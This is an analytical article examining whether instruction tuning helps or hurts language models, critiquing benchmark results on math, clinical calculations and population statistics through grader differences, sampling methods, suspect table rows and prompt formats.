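| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
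| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions, and the five largest did so by 27 to 33 points. With eight examples, no gap was larger than about 7 points, and the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four. Munjal and colleagues suggest that the tuned models rely more on particular patterns in the prompt than on their own reasoning.

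The tuned models' zero-shot scores seem a poor measure of mathematical ability. The smallest model scores 84.8%, while Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, scores 67.6%. Yet Kimi K2 reaches 94.2% on Math-500, whose problems are much harder. It seems more likely that the large tuned models solved many of the school problems and that the scoring missed their correct answers.

The instructions to the tuned models may have contributed. The models had to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the prompt asked for "the required score", a phrase that suits a clinical scale better than a math word problem. Eight examples would have cleared up any confusion about what to write. But JSON can't be the whole explanation if the models also used it on Math-500. Reading a sample of the failed GSM8K answers would probably show the cause.

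The format requirements were looser for the base models. They wrote freely, and a separate small model, Qwen3 0.6B, then picked the first final answer out of the text without seeing the question. Only the tuned models had to meet a strict format. In other comparisons, such as the experiment by Hassid and colleagues, a strict format usually penalises the base model.

### What pass@20 rewards

Munjal and colleagues also drew the 20 answers in two different ways. For the base models they used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens and continues each one with the most probable tokens. That forces 20 different openings. For the tuned models they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature changes the chance of drawing token $i$ from the model's own probability $p_i$ to

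$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. At $T = 0.05$ the exponent is 20. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the second one comes up about once in 3,300 draws. Only near ties survive: at 51% and 49%, the second token still comes up 31% of the time. A long solution may contain several near ties, so the 20 answers need not be identical, but they will usually differ much less than answers with 20 different openings.

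This matters because varied attempts can raise a model's pass@20 score. In an invented example, a base model has a 15% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt. Its tuned version solves 70% of the problems every time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 70% |
| 4 | 48% | 70% |
| 8 | 73% | 70% |
| 20 | 96% | 70% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who asks once, but someone who can check 20 answers and keep a correct one will do far better with the base model. Real models can show a milder form of this effect. Olmo 3 Think's large lead over its base model on GSM8K almost vanished after 16 attempts.

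Munjal and colleagues report only pass@20, so their results don't show which model would do better with a single answer. They wanted to see what base models could do with stronger sampling, and they acknowledge that they left applying the same sampling method to both kinds of model for later work. Without tuning or examples, the base version of Kimi K2 produced at least one correct answer in 20 attempts on nearly 99% of the school problems. This supports the view that tuning gives access to skills the model already learned in pretraining, but not the stronger claim that tuning makes a model worse at mathematics.

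### Two graders on Math-500

The Math-500 answers are in LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which the same number can take several forms. Munjal and colleagues checked the answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math Verify. The table's base and tuned scores come from the standard grader. A positive gap means the tuned model scored higher.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap, standard grader | Gap, Math Verify |
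|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 75.0 | 78.0 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM 3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

With the standard grader, tuning appears to lower the scores of the two middle-sized Qwen models by 11 to 12 points. With Math Verify, the loss almost disappears. For the 14-billion-parameter model, changing the grader raises the tuned score by 6.4 points and lowers the base score by 3.6. The change also reverses which version of Kimi K2 scores higher, base or tuned, but the gap is two questions out of 500 with either grader.

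Neither program grades answers reliably. When Munjal and colleagues read some of the answers, they found that Math Verify had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both programs rejected a plain "C" where the reference answer was "(C)" in text formatting.

The two 3-billion-parameter models gain most from tuning, whichever grader is used, and they still gain under a sampling method that favours base models. At Google and Anthropic, by contrast, small models did worse after tuning. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3 0.6B gains just 3 to 5 points. Earlier Qwen models had instruction data in their pretraining, and if Qwen3 did too, its base version had less left to learn from tuning.

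The researchers also tested four of the tuned models on Math Perturb Hard, 279 problems that resemble familiar ones but need a different solution. Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%, and Kimi K2 from 94.2% to 76.3%. The researchers read this as a sign that tuned models generalise poorly. But they give no scores for base models on these problems, so we can't tell whether tuning caused the weakness, and the altered problems may be harder. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. Qwen3 14B drops by 38 points with the standard grader and by 16 with Math Verify.

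### Clinical calculations

MedCalc contains more than 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, such as working out a dose or a patient's risk score. Munjal and colleagues chose it to see whether gains from tuning carry over to a specialised field. They tested the tuned models with a plain request, with an instruction to think step by step, and with one worked example.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, plain request | Tuned, step by step | Base, one example | Tuned, one example |
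|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| SmolLM 3B | 61.9 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 62.1 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 79.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7 | 21.8 | 44.9 | 61.6 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.0 | 40.9 | 65.8 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2 | 38.0 | 70.1 | 89.4 | 74.8 |

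The base model leads in six of the eight pairs when the tuned model reasons step by step, and in seven when both see an example. The wording of the request can change which model leads. The tuned DeepSeek V3.1 scores 22 points below its base version with the plain request, but 3 points above it with the instruction to reason. The paper gives all eight base models the same score in both zero-shot settings, so it can't show how much the instruction affects a base model.

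Some of the base scores look like mistakes. MedCalc has seven categories, and the zero-shot base rows for SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B agree to two decimal places in six of them. The models come from different developers, so the match is hard to explain. They are also the only base models that do worse with an example than without, and Llama 3 3B is listed ten points above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The one-example row for the base version of Qwen3 0.6B also matches the zero-shot row for Qwen3 8B in every category. The two largest zero-shot gaps in the step-by-step comparison, 33 points for Llama 3 3B and 23 for SmolLM, depend on the suspicious rows.

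Lucky guesses may explain part of what remains. Many clinical scores for risk, severity and diagnosis are small whole numbers. If the answer is one of ten numbers, 20 independent random guesses have a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, chance of including it. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B scores 93% on diagnosis but only 10% on dosage and 5% on dates, where guessing is much harder. Tuned Kimi K2, which is more than a thousand times as large, scores 68% on diagnosis.

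The results by category fit this explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, the base model wins 23 of the 24 comparisons on risk, severity and diagnosis, and 21 of the 32 on laboratory values, physical measurements, dates and dosages. Base models therefore still have an advantage where guessing helps less, though eight of those 21 wins come from the suspicious rows.

### Knowledge of population statistics

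Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (November 2025) found the opposite in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark tests whether models know how common things are in the US population, such as diabetes among people of a given age and income. They compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks. The tuned version did at least as well as the base model in all five pairs.

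One of their two methods asks a question about a single person, such as whether someone aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters of the options. The other asks the model to choose a range for the probability. Each task's score compares the model's distance from the survey data with the distance of an ignorant guess:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{guess}}},\; 0\right)$$

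Here $D$ adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the population. The guess is either an even split or a flat yes or no, whichever is closer to the data. Suppose the true share is 20%. A model that estimates 30% is off by 10 points on "yes" and 10 on "no", so its distance is 0.2. The closer guess, a flat "no", has a distance of 0.4, so the model scores 50.

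The researchers read the model's probabilities once instead of collecting 20 answers, so a model gains nothing from varying its answers in this test. Tuned models may also do better because they have practised with lettered options. Plečko and colleagues average the first method's results over different orders of the options. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 70% whichever answer it labels, the average is an even split, which scores zero in the example. A tuned model that has learned to connect letters with answers could score above zero without knowing any more statistics. Many of the gains were in fact rises from zero.

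The paper's main text says that tuning helped in some cases and hurt in others, which seems to contradict the appendix. Both can be true if the main text is referring to individual tasks, since DeepSeek and Gemma 3 got worse at some tasks even though their overall scores did not drop. Also, because scores are floored at zero, they don't show any change in a model that stays worse than the ignorant guess.

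The tuned models scored higher, but all the models did poorly. The best model averaged 17 points out of 100 on these 94 tasks with the first method and 33 with the second. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues further trained two models on 2,500 invented life stories whose facts followed the survey proportions, but saw few consistent gains.

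### Prompt formats and the model reports of 2026

Whether a prompt lists the options together or scores each one separately can affect results more than tuning does. In HELM, Liang and colleagues tested Meta's untuned OPT, with 175 billion parameters, on HellaSwag. It scored 79.1% when each ending had its own zero-shot prompt, but 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when the endings were listed together after five examples in the same form. A tuned model scoring 60% would lose to OPT in the first format and beat it in the second. Liang and colleagues add that the best format differs from model to model, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison fair.

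Newer base models are still sensitive to format. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares base models using identical prompts and scoring programs. On its main version of MMLU, one model scores 74.6% and another 77.4%. On a version with five examples, the order reverses, with the first at 76.7% and the second at 71.9%. In the cloze version, which scores the answers themselves as continuations, both fall below 50%. A gain of a few points on MMLU from tuning could easily depend on which version the developer chose.

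*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter model, follows OLMES, a testing standard meant to address this. Testers score a base model both with listed options and by continuation, and report the better result. The base model then doesn't lose points just because it can't use answer letters, which should make the measured gain from tuning smaller. For MMLU, however, the report uses only the lettered format to save computation. OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9% there, hardly better than guessing, so tuning could produce a large apparent gain in knowledge just by teaching it the format.

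Which version scores higher can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares two tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, one trained with SFT and one also trained with PPO. The SFT version scored slightly higher when both answered directly (12.2% to 11.0%), but the PPO version scored much higher when they reasoned first (73.9% to 54.8%). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has one comparison of finished models with reasoning switched off and another for the reasoning mode.

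Developers' averages are a poor guide to the total gain from tuning, because they often cover different tests before and after it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 71.6 after SFT and 73.2 for the final reasoning model, so the later stages added 1.6 points. Its table for tuned models covers 12 tests, only six of which also appear in the 15-test table for base models. The base table includes easy multiple-choice tests such as BoolQ, and the tuned table includes competition mathematics. Subtracting the base average from the tuned one would mix the effect of tuning with a change in difficulty.
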